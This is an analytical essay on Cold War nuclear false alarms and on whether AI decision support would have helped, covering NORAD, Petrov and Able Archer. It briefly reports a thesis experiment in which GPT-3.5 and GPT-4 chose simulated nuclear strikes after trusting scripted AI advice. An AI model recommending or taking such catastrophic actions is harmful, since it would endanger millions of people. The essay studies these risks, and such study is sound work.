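Classifying signals correctly would not have helped in March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A perfect classifier would have confirmed that it was a Soviet missile, but the officers needed to know where it was going, which only further tracking could show.

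### Noise from the sun

On 23 May 1967 a burst of radio noise from the sun left all three BMEWS sites, in Greenland, Alaska and England, without usable signals, and officers suspected Soviet jamming. The Air Force began to ready more aircraft, but kept them on the ground after its own solar forecasters explained the noise. Much of this account rests on what retired officers recalled decades later, and it is unclear how long the suspicion lasted.

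A missile classifier would have had nothing to classify. A decision-support system might even have increased the alarm, because interference with a warning radar could count as evidence of an attack. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could jam or black out BMEWS, but that doing so might give the attack away. Any system that treated the three distant radars as independent would have flagged their simultaneous failure as suspicious. An AI adviser trained on the doctrine of the time would probably have recommended a higher alert.

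If it had also had solar data, the AI could have done what the forecasters did, and perhaps sent the explanation to every command post along with the alarm. That would have been a real improvement on relying on the right people to call each other in time, but a standing order to consult the forecasters whenever several radars failed would have achieved most of it. The AI would also have needed to distinguish between radars detecting no missiles and radars being unable to detect them, because a solar storm can explain the noise without ruling out an attack.

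### A rehearsal on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers displayed a test scenario of a large Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles on the way. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real. Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received satellite and radar data directly, noticed that the satellites and radars showed nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

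No nuclear forces went on higher alert. But ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Archive also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, in which Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch, find out the intended targets, and check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. He called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter, to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Gates's account is second-hand, and its numbers do not match Brown's. An Archive headline gives another figure, 1,400.

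The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing software on its warning computer and the simulated attack somehow reached the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

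The outcome of a replay depends almost entirely on where the AI gets its data. If it received the same data as NORAD's screens, it would have seen an exercise scenario written to look like a Soviet attack. Since there were no real attacks to learn from, its training set would have consisted largely of similar scenarios, perhaps including this one, and it would have confirmed the attack with great confidence. It could also have answered Brzezinski's question about targets, because a good scenario includes them. An officer who doubted the screens would then have had to argue against a detailed, fluent description of the attack.

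If the AI instead read the satellite and radar data directly, it could have pointed out within seconds that no sensor had detected a launch. Officers did so in under a minute, so the gain at SAC would have been small. The AI might have helped more with the phone calls to Brzezinski. In Gates's version, Brzezinski heard the number of missiles in the first two calls but the reason for doubt only in the third. An AI that wrote the first report might have included both. A form with a required line for which sensors had detected the missiles would also have done this.

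NORAD responded by separating testing from the warning system. It banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without telling everyone concerned, and later built a test centre elsewhere in Colorado for $16 million. This removed the cause, and the GAO expected it to prevent a repeat. NORAD had known about the weakness before the 1979 incident, but its request for a separate test computer had been refused for lack of funds.

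### The chip that wrote twos

The June 1980 failure was simpler. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, describes three failures. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

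On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose display showed none because it received the data by another route. SAC still had its bomber crews start their engines within two minutes. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly already landed.

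The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under standard procedure the conference triggered other actions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

The officers recognised the error much sooner, within two or three minutes, according to what Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). Hart and Goldwater list their reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers changed in ways that made no sense for an attack, and the command posts were receiving different information. A computer of the time could have checked all of these without AI.

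Simple checks can still fail. After 3 June NORAD installed a program to catch the same error, and on 6 June, when the fault came back, the program missed it and the crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. A check only works if it sits in the right place. If a computer adds an error-detecting code after the chip has already changed a zero to a two, the code will match the wrong number perfectly. NORAD later combined several measures:

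- Programs followed each message through its preparation to make sure that what went out matched what had come in.
- A new display at NORAD showed what the other posts were receiving.
- The line checks no longer looked like attack warnings.
- SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

Changing SAC's instructions probably mattered more than any advice from an AI could have. The duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so crews would have started their engines even if an AI had called the warning false. Brown defended the early alert because bombers kept on the ground need time to escape. An AI could have reduced such alerts only if SAC had trusted it enough to wait.

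AI could also have hidden a useful clue. The command posts disagreed, which is a sign of a communications fault. The Defense Innovation Unit now wants software that merges every feed into one picture, and that software would have to show such disagreements instead of hiding them. If four posts had used the same AI on the same corrupted data, they would all have reached the same wrong conclusion.

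Hart and Goldwater deny that the alarm brought the United States close to nuclear war. Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the false warnings of the period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Sagan's point is the hardest to dismiss, because the checks in June 1980 worked when officers had little reason to expect an attack.

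### What a warning is worth

The effect of expectations can be calculated. The base rate is how likely an attack was before the warning arrived. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that set off a warning, and the false-alarm rate is how often a warning appears when there is no attack. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds of attack after the warning = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

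Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a Soviet attack is one in a million on a calm day and one in a thousand on a day of crisis. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a serious false warning on 1% of days without one. Only the false-warning rate has any basis in the record. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months come to about one every 137 days, which is close to 1%.

The sensor's warning multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. This raises them from one in a million to about one in 10,000 on a calm day, and from about one in a thousand to about one in ten (a 9% probability) on a crisis day.

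If a second, independent sensor confirms 99% of real attacks and 1% of false warnings, its confirmation raises the odds of a real attack by another factor of 99. Alternatively, a classifier could be added to a single sensor, cutting false alarms tenfold, to 0.1%, but also rejecting some real attacks, so that the hit rate falls to 90%. A warning would then multiply the odds by 900.

| Warning from | Chance of attack, calm day | Chance of attack, crisis day | Real attacks missed |
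|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | About 1 in 100 | 91% | 2% |
| One sensor with the classifier | About 1 in 1,100 | 47% | 10% |

When tension is low, an attack warning is probably false even if two sensors agree. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes a similar point about the false warning of November 1979, when low tension made people sceptical from the start. In a crisis, the same two readings would mean an attack was very likely, even though the sensors would be no more reliable.

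Here the second sensor raises the odds further than the classifier does and misses fewer attacks. The American system already relied on this idea. Its satellites sensed heat and its radars did not, so one natural cause was unlikely to cause false alarms in both. But the calculation holds only if the sensors are independent. Two screens fed by the same NORAD computer count as one source, and a test scenario that simulated both satellites and radars would have defeated the check.

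A less obvious drawback of the classifier is that, although it removes nine in ten false alarms, it makes the rest about five times as believable in a crisis. Suppose a president would launch on one in every hundred false warnings from the ordinary sensor. The classifier then reduces the risk of a mistaken launch only if the president would launch on fewer than one in ten of the false warnings that remain. That may be likely, but people do not always act in proportion to their beliefs, and a president who would wait when the chance of a real attack is 9% might launch when it is 47%.

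Commanders might also have refused to accept so many missed attacks. Wainstein and colleagues describe how SAC's bombers needed 15 minutes' warning to take off, and in the early 1960s SAC kept half the force ready to do so. A missed attack could have destroyed them. Engineers could have set the classifier to keep more of the doubtful signals, which would have preserved some real warnings but also let back in some of the false alarms. Hart and Goldwater describe the same tradeoff in the satellite system, whose operators wanted it sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming them with irrelevant detections. AI might have improved this tradeoff but could not have eliminated it.

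### Error rates that nobody can measure

All of this depends on error rates, and no one knows how reliably a real attack would be detected, because there has never been one. The closest substitute is missile tests. In 1966 and 1967 an American over-the-horizon radar system detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches of intercontinental missiles, or 94%, according to Wainstein and colleagues. But a test usually involves a single missile on a familiar route, whereas an attack might involve hundreds at once, some from submarines close to the coast, while the attacker jammed the radars.

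To show with 95% confidence that a classifier catches at least 99% of attacks, engineers would need to see it catch about 300 real attacks in a row. They could run 300 simulated attacks, but that would measure how well the AI recognises simulations, and the false warning of November 1979 happened because a simulated attack was mistaken for a real one.

False alarms are easier to study because the routine conferences would have supplied thousands of examples, but serious false alarms are rarer. If a classifier had cut the rate of the four threat assessment conferences to a tenth, NORAD would have waited an average of nearly four years for the next one. By then its sensors and computers would have changed, and the kinds of fault they produced might have changed too.

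The best argument for AI is that NORAD's repairs dealt with faults that had already occurred. Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures, but that false events had not stopped. An AI system that had learned what normal data looked like might have noticed a new kind of fault that nobody had anticipated. But it would also have flagged a real attack as abnormal, because its training data would have contained nothing similar. To distinguish a fault from an attack, it would have had to check whether an independent sensor detected the missiles, and the officers of 1979 and 1980 did that within minutes.

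## Would AI have done better than Stanislav Petrov in 1983?

In the American false warnings, officers could check doubtful data against other sensors and command posts, but Stanislav Petrov had less information to work with. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that processed data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites, and the alarm he received had the system's highest reliability rating.

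### Five launches from Montana

The satellite system, Oko ("eye"), had entered service in December 1982, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that it was not fully ready. Oko was meant to give Soviet leaders more warning time. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet radars gave them at most 15 minutes, which satellites might extend to 30.

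The same article attributes the false alarm to the alignment of a satellite, a missile base and the sun. Oko's satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a long path through the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. In this alignment, near the autumn equinox, high clouds over the base could reflect sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor from above most of the air that should have absorbed it. The role of the clouds is an informed guess, but it is consistent with the repairs Soviet engineers made afterwards.

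Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up in red. A minute later the siren sounded again, Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, and after the fifth reported launch the display changed to "missile strike". His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch. Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm. He became sure only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

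Petrov gave several reasons for his decision in later interviews. His briefings had described an American attack as massive, and five missiles were too few. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year. The system was new, and he knew it produced false alarms. He was also suspicious because the signal had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, and he doubted that a real one could have done so under those conditions. The ground radars showed nothing. Even with these reasons, he was "only 50/50", he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

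The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive and the radars can see it only for the last 15 minutes, blank radar screens are what a real attack would also produce for the first 15. Russia Matters gives Petrov ten minutes to decide. If he used no more than that, the radars could not yet have helped him. (Some accounts mention telescopes as well as radars, so part of what reassured him may have been the visual picture.)

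Petrov told his story only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and most of his interviews came decades later. Podvig sees no reason to doubt him. But nobody can say which of his reasons mattered most that night, and an AI would need different information for each.

### Would anyone have launched?

In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The BBC article describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain if he had reported an attack. Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009) quotes Bruce Blair of the World Security Institute, who thought the incident was "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war".

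Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who specialises in Soviet nuclear forces, thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Petrov's bunker was at the bottom of a chain that ran through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff. The alarm apparently went all the way up automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly often. In January 1978, a radar commander in the Far East ran training data on a live computer to impress a visiting party official, and every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact, and nobody started the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

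That procedure was deliberately slow. In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for it. This probably required a conference call between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, partly because its radars would detect an attack too late and partly because it expected enough of its missiles to survive. In the early 1980s it was preparing for the option of launching during an attack, but Podvig says that this too would have required explosions first. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes him as saying in an interview that "nobody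 would've pressed the button".

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, also plays down the danger, but he told the Los Angeles Times that the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation. The difference matters because a second technical fault could have produced a false radar track, whereas a false report of a nuclear explosion is hard to imagine.

Other evidence points the other way. RFE/RL reports former KGB general Oleg Kalugin's view that Soviet leaders were frightened enough to consider striking first. A deliberate first strike would not have needed a satellite alarm, although an unexplained alarm might have made the leaders more nervous. Podvig himself writes that the threshold for the preliminary command was "not prohibitively high", and Chatham House suggests that the false alarm could have led to that command, which would have left Soviet forces one order away from launching.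 Podvig also relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because there are hardly any documents available. He admits in a 2022 essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

His account is still the best supported because it describes the actual steps between an alarm and a launch, which the popular version omits. The chance of war that night was probably small, so an AI could have reduced the risk only slightly, though it could also have increased it.

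### A better classifier

In the most modest replay, an AI inside the satellite system decides whether a bright spot is a rocket. Oko already did this automatically. Podvig writes that its designers were particularly proud that computers rather than people made the assessment. The 28 or 29 checks built into that design all failed together, and a high-level commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. An AI added as another check would have helped only if it used information that the others had ignored.

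An AI classifier might have distinguished missiles from reflections by how the light changed over time. A rocket climbs and speeds up for a few minutes until its engines burn out, whereas a reflection stays on its cloud and fades as the sun moves. A classifier trained on both could probably have learned the difference, if the sensor was good enough to show it. American test launches could have supplied examples of rockets. Examples of reflections would have been harder to find, because September 1983 was Oko's first autumn equinox in official service. Engineers had been developing the system since the early 1970s and may have had some earlier recordings. Without examples of this kind of glare, though, a classifier might well have been as confident as Oko was in labeling it a launch.

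The visual picture would have been a better source. The infrared sensor showed five launches, while the visual picture showed none. Software that compared the two could have lowered the alarm's reliability rating before it left the bunker. Petrov's crew made the same comparison by eye within minutes, but the alarm had already gone up the chain of command.

Soviet engineers chose other remedies. The next year they apparently began using a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic, so that two satellites would always view the missile fields from very different angles. Sunlight can blind one of them at a given moment but not both. The engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. Such a filter needs only a table of when the sun, the satellite and the missile field line up. But a filter that discards everything during those minutes would also discard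 real launches, which the second satellite can still detect.

Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* judges that the system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. A well-calibrated classifier might therefore have given any report of five missiles a low confidence rating, whatever the light looked like.

A classifier with the right training would probably have ended the alarm sooner, and perhaps prevented it. Of the three replays, this is the one where AI most clearly helps, although an extra satellite was a better fix.

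### An adviser beside Petrov

A more ambitious replay would give Petrov an AI adviser that uses everything reaching the bunker to estimate how likely an attack is. Its value would depend on how much information it had about Oko, which Petrov knew well. According to Russia Matters, he was deputy head of the department that wrote the system's algorithms and spent most of his time tuning its software. TIME reports that he had helped to design and install the facility. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that he could overrule his console because he understood how the satellites worked and how they could fail, and that an opaque AI gives its user no such understanding.

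An AI adviser could have learned the same things from Oko's maintenance logs and records of earlier false alarms, but only if somebody had supplied them. Podvig describes a nuclear bureaucracy so secretive and divided that its members had little chance to learn from one another's accidents. If the satellite designers had trained the adviser on their own test results, its advice would have reflected their confidence in the system instead of Petrov's doubts. Its agreement with the alarm would then have wrongly looked like an independent second opinion.

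An adviser with good records could have told Petrov that the sun was in line with Malmstrom, that the visual picture showed no missiles, and that a five-missile launch did not match any American plan he had heard of. It should also have told him that blank radar screens proved nothing yet. That would have removed one of his reasons for calm, but the other points would probably have outweighed that loss.

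The worst case is an AI adviser that is nearly always right but is wrong that night. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green discuss this danger in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* and cite Petrov as a person who did not succumb to automation bias. They point out that the siren and flashing red screen, meant to get an operator's attention, can also worsen the bias. Their counterexample is the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Army investigators found that these crews worked in a culture of "trusting the system without question".

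Petrov and the Patriot crews differed in experience as well as character, since Petrov had seen his system fail while the crews had learned to trust theirs.

### Automation bias in experiments

The closest experiment to Petrov's night comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. In the experiment, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises they learned whether North Korea had launched.

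Some participants had no AI. The others also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data but actually scripted by the experimenter for the test. One group saw sensible assessments in all four practice crises, while another saw an obviously unreasonable alarm in one of them. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

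| Experience before the fifth crisis | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

When the AI had a reliable record, the share of people who launched more than tripled, but a single failure removed the effect. Participants knew that the AI had used the same 25 indicators they could see, so it had no extra information that would have justified following it. But Tao estimates that participants tended to launch once they thought an enemy launch was about 61% likely, so simply accepting the AI's estimate of 67% put them just past that point.

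The percentages fit groups of only 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean that 11 people launched after advice from a reliable AI, compared with three who had no AI and four who had seen it fail. With groups this small, the true effect of the reliable AI could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. In addition, 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and answering a survey is very different from being on duty in a bunker at midnight. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert. People might have followed a trusted general just as readily, in which case the problem would be deference to advisers, whether human or AI.

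The thesis also ran the test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis, but after reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Later studies of military personnel have had more mixed results. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Tao's study did not include this comparison with human advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

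West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers; the course director emailed 529, and 236 took part. Their task was to identify targets, and they faced no incoming missiles.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested people closer to real operations, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. Participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, rather than automation bias. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to its advice and weighed it more thoughtfully.

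Behaviour in an experiment may differ from behaviour in a war. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage of the study about Lavender, a real Israeli targeting system. Its operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong.

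If the Israeli result carries over to nuclear warning, where the possible damage is enormous, a watch officer might resist a machine that reports an attack, which would have helped in 1983. But aversion can also make people reject correct reports that there is no threat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew disbelieved a computer that had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. An officer who distrusted AI might likewise have ignored its correct conclusion that sunlight had caused the alarm.

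The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the people in them had different experiences with the machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Both can be true if seeing automation fail protects people from the bias. Petrov had that experience, like Tao's participants who had seen the AI make a mistake. A more reliable system would have given later officers less reason to doubt it.

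Tao recommends showing operators simulated failures during training. This is easy to do and the experiment supports it, but the experiment tested only a false alarm, so it did not show whether people who had seen the AI fail would also ignore it when it was right. Commanders who feared a surprise attack would want to know that before training watch officers to doubt their equipment.

### An AI in Petrov's post

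In the boldest replay, an AI replaces Petrov and writes the assessment that goes to the early-warning army, though it still cannot launch anything. The usual objection is that a machine would have followed protocol. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat Petrov's decision as an act of disobedience and ask whether military AI systems can allow for such disobedience.

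It is unclear whether Petrov disobeyed his protocol. According to the BBC, it required him to base his decision on the computer readouts, which he did not do. But Forden and colleagues describe validating the satellites' warnings as his centre's job, and that requires more than repeating the computer's output. Relaying the alarm to the General Staff required no judgement and seems to have happened without Petrov's help. The AI would therefore replace his second message, in which he said that the alarm was false.

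A program with fixed rules would probably have got that message wrong. If its rule was to confirm any alarm with the highest reliability and no equipment fault, it would have confirmed this one. The General Staff would then have received two matching messages, both caused by the same sunlight.

A system that could reason about American strategy might have done better. Petrov's thought that nobody starts a war with five missiles drew on briefings that an attack would be massive, and anyone could have put those briefings into a machine's training data. The inference is also easy to state as a probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that one American attack in a hundred would begin with about five missiles, while nearly all false alarms from sunlight would show only a few. Seeing five missiles would then make an attack about a hundred times less likely than the alarm alone suggested.

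The Brookings commentary predicts that the AI would reach the opposite conclusion, that five missiles were an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. An AI could make that inference too, but it is a poor one. An attacker who wants to kill leaders before they can react needs missiles that arrive quickly. Missiles from Montana would have taken half an hour, and American submarines could have fired from much closer. To see this, an AI would have had to learn about flight times as well as decapitation strikes, and one trained mostly on alarming Soviet assessments of American intentions might have given flight times too little weight.

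The inference also works only when a false alarm is small, as Petrov's was. A person or machine that relied on the number of missiles would have believed NORAD's false warning of 200 missiles in November 1979. Petrov's other reasons for doubt, the lack of visual confirmation and the system's poor record, would have protected him against a larger false alarm too.

An AI might also have reported its doubts differently. Petrov firmly told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he privately thought the odds were even. A system that shared his estimate and was built to report its true confidence would have told the General Staff there was a 50% chance of an American attack, which is far more frightening than what he said. A well-calibrated system should have given a much lower figure, because attacks are so rare. But even "5%" might have alarmed headquarters more than Petrov's flat denial.

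How much replacing officers with AI would have mattered depends on what those officers would have done. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, trained to obey, would have raised the alarm. One incident suggests that he underrated Soviet officers. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent a combat alert order to about thirty missile-force command centres. Only one put its unit on alert, Podvig writes, and the others recognised the mistake. Soviet operators generally regarded their warning equipment as unreliable. An alert order in a calm year is easier to doubt than a warning of five missiles in 1983, but the incident makes it less likely that Petrov was the only officer who would have hesitated.

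As long as people run the higher command centres, those centres limit the damage a bad AI could do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a typical officer in Petrov's post would have confirmed the alarm half the time, that the higher centres would then have believed it one time in ten, and that the leaders would then have launched before any explosion one time in a hundred. The chance of war would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. An AI that always confirmed such alarms would raise it to one in 1,000, and one that always recognised sunlight as the cause would reduce it to zero.

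If the Soviet military had also installed the AI in the higher centres, and it had confirmed such alarms half the time, like the typical officer, those centres would have repeated its mistakes instead of catching them. The chance of war would then have been 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 200. That is ten times the original risk, even though the AI was no worse than the officer it replaced. Tao recommends training such systems on different data and keeping each from reading the others' output. Using different data would have been difficult in 1983, since all the systems would have had to learn about Oko's false alarms from the same short record.

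## Would AI have read the Able Archer 83 exercise correctly?

Petrov's false alarm in September 1983 came from satellites reporting missiles that did not exist. Six weeks later, during Able Archer, Soviet intelligence received accurate signals that NATO headquarters were exchanging orders for nuclear strikes and that American aircraft were rolling out of their hangars with what looked like warheads on board. An AI would have had to work out what NATO intended, because filtering out false signals would not have helped.

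### The exercise

Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchange orders and reports while few troops move. NATO held it every year to practise releasing nuclear weapons, and in 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. It concluded Autumn Forge, a series of larger manoeuvres for which the United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe in radio silence, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

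The historian Simon Miles summarises the exercise's script in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then cross into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replies with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When the strikes fail to stop the advance, NATO launches an all-out attack.

The fullest official account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the US government released in 2015. The Board points out that the 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. NATO forces had previously started at general alert, but in 1983 messages moved them, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Staff tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads. The National Security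 Archive (2013) counts at least four new components in the exercise, which is commonly described as routine.

The exercise came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada, and it was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these missiles would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, assuming a range of 2,500 kilometres. The actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to appear in public.

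### The Soviet alert and Perroots's advice

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. According to the Board, from 4 to 10 November they stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air crews had to be ready within 30 minutes, day and night, and commanders assigned them priority targets. Soviet aircraft also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

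American intelligence saw only part of this at the time. The halt in flying overlapped with the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, a public holiday, so it did not look odd at first. Analysts learned the full extent of the alert two weeks after the exercise ended.

When the Americans detected higher Soviet readiness, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, recommended leaving US readiness unchanged. Brookings credits him with realising what was going on, but the Board calls the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told officers like him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. The Board took up the matter after Perroots wrote to it in January 1989, shortly before retiring. His memorandum was still secret when the Board's report came out, and the National Security Archive sued for it in 2019, according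 to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

### How dangerous was it?

The Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt a NATO strike launched under cover of Able Archer, or to counterattack. But it found the extent of Soviet worry hard to judge, noted that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation, and offered its account as a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. Much of the Board's criticism concerns method. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 had declared that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, although the analysts admitted they knew little about how those leaders thought.

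Nate Jones of the National Security Archive takes the scare even more seriously. Miles quotes him as arguing that the Soviet Union feared the exercise "could potentially be an actual planned nuclear attack". When the Board's report came out, the National Security Archive (2015) presented it as showing that the war scare was real. Just after the exercise, Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, warned that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" (National Security Archive (2018)). But a defence minister had reason to talk up the threat anyway, so the warning is weak evidence of what he privately believed.

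Miles concedes that tension was high and that some Soviet air bases and missile sites raised their readiness, but he denies that Soviet leaders feared an attack or considered striking first. East German intelligence knew the exercise's script in advance. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet monitors listened every hour to the test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. Miles adds that commanders who expected an attack would hardly have accepted Petrov's word so quickly in September.

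Miles also argues from the timing of the alert, which he says ended on 9 November, just as the script reached the use of nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been most alert. The Board says it ended on 11 November, along with the exercise. If the Board is right, this argument fails. Much of Miles's other evidence comes from before or after the exercise: an East German briefing from September, a Czechoslovak report from 1984, and interviews with Soviet officials years later. The most relevant Soviet archives remain closed.

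Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, also rejects the idea that the exercise nearly led to disaster. He thinks Soviet observers stayed calm because they knew they were watching an exercise. But he still thinks it offers lessons about handling great tension. Jones calls that point compelling in a letter that otherwise corrects Barrass's facts, including the dates of the exercise (Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017)).

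Many accounts of the scare can be traced to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November suggesting that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive. Mark Kramer, another historian who doubts the near-miss, suspects that Gordievsky misinterpreted reports of unfounded rumours. There is more support for Gordievsky's account of the wider Soviet fears of the early 1980s, which a CIA (1997) history described as closer to genuine than to propaganda.

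There is much better evidence that some Soviet commanders took precautions than that the Kremlin panicked. War was probably unlikely that week, but an American reaction to the Soviet alert could have made it more likely, which is why Perroots's advice matters even if Miles is right about the Politburo.

### How RYaN worked

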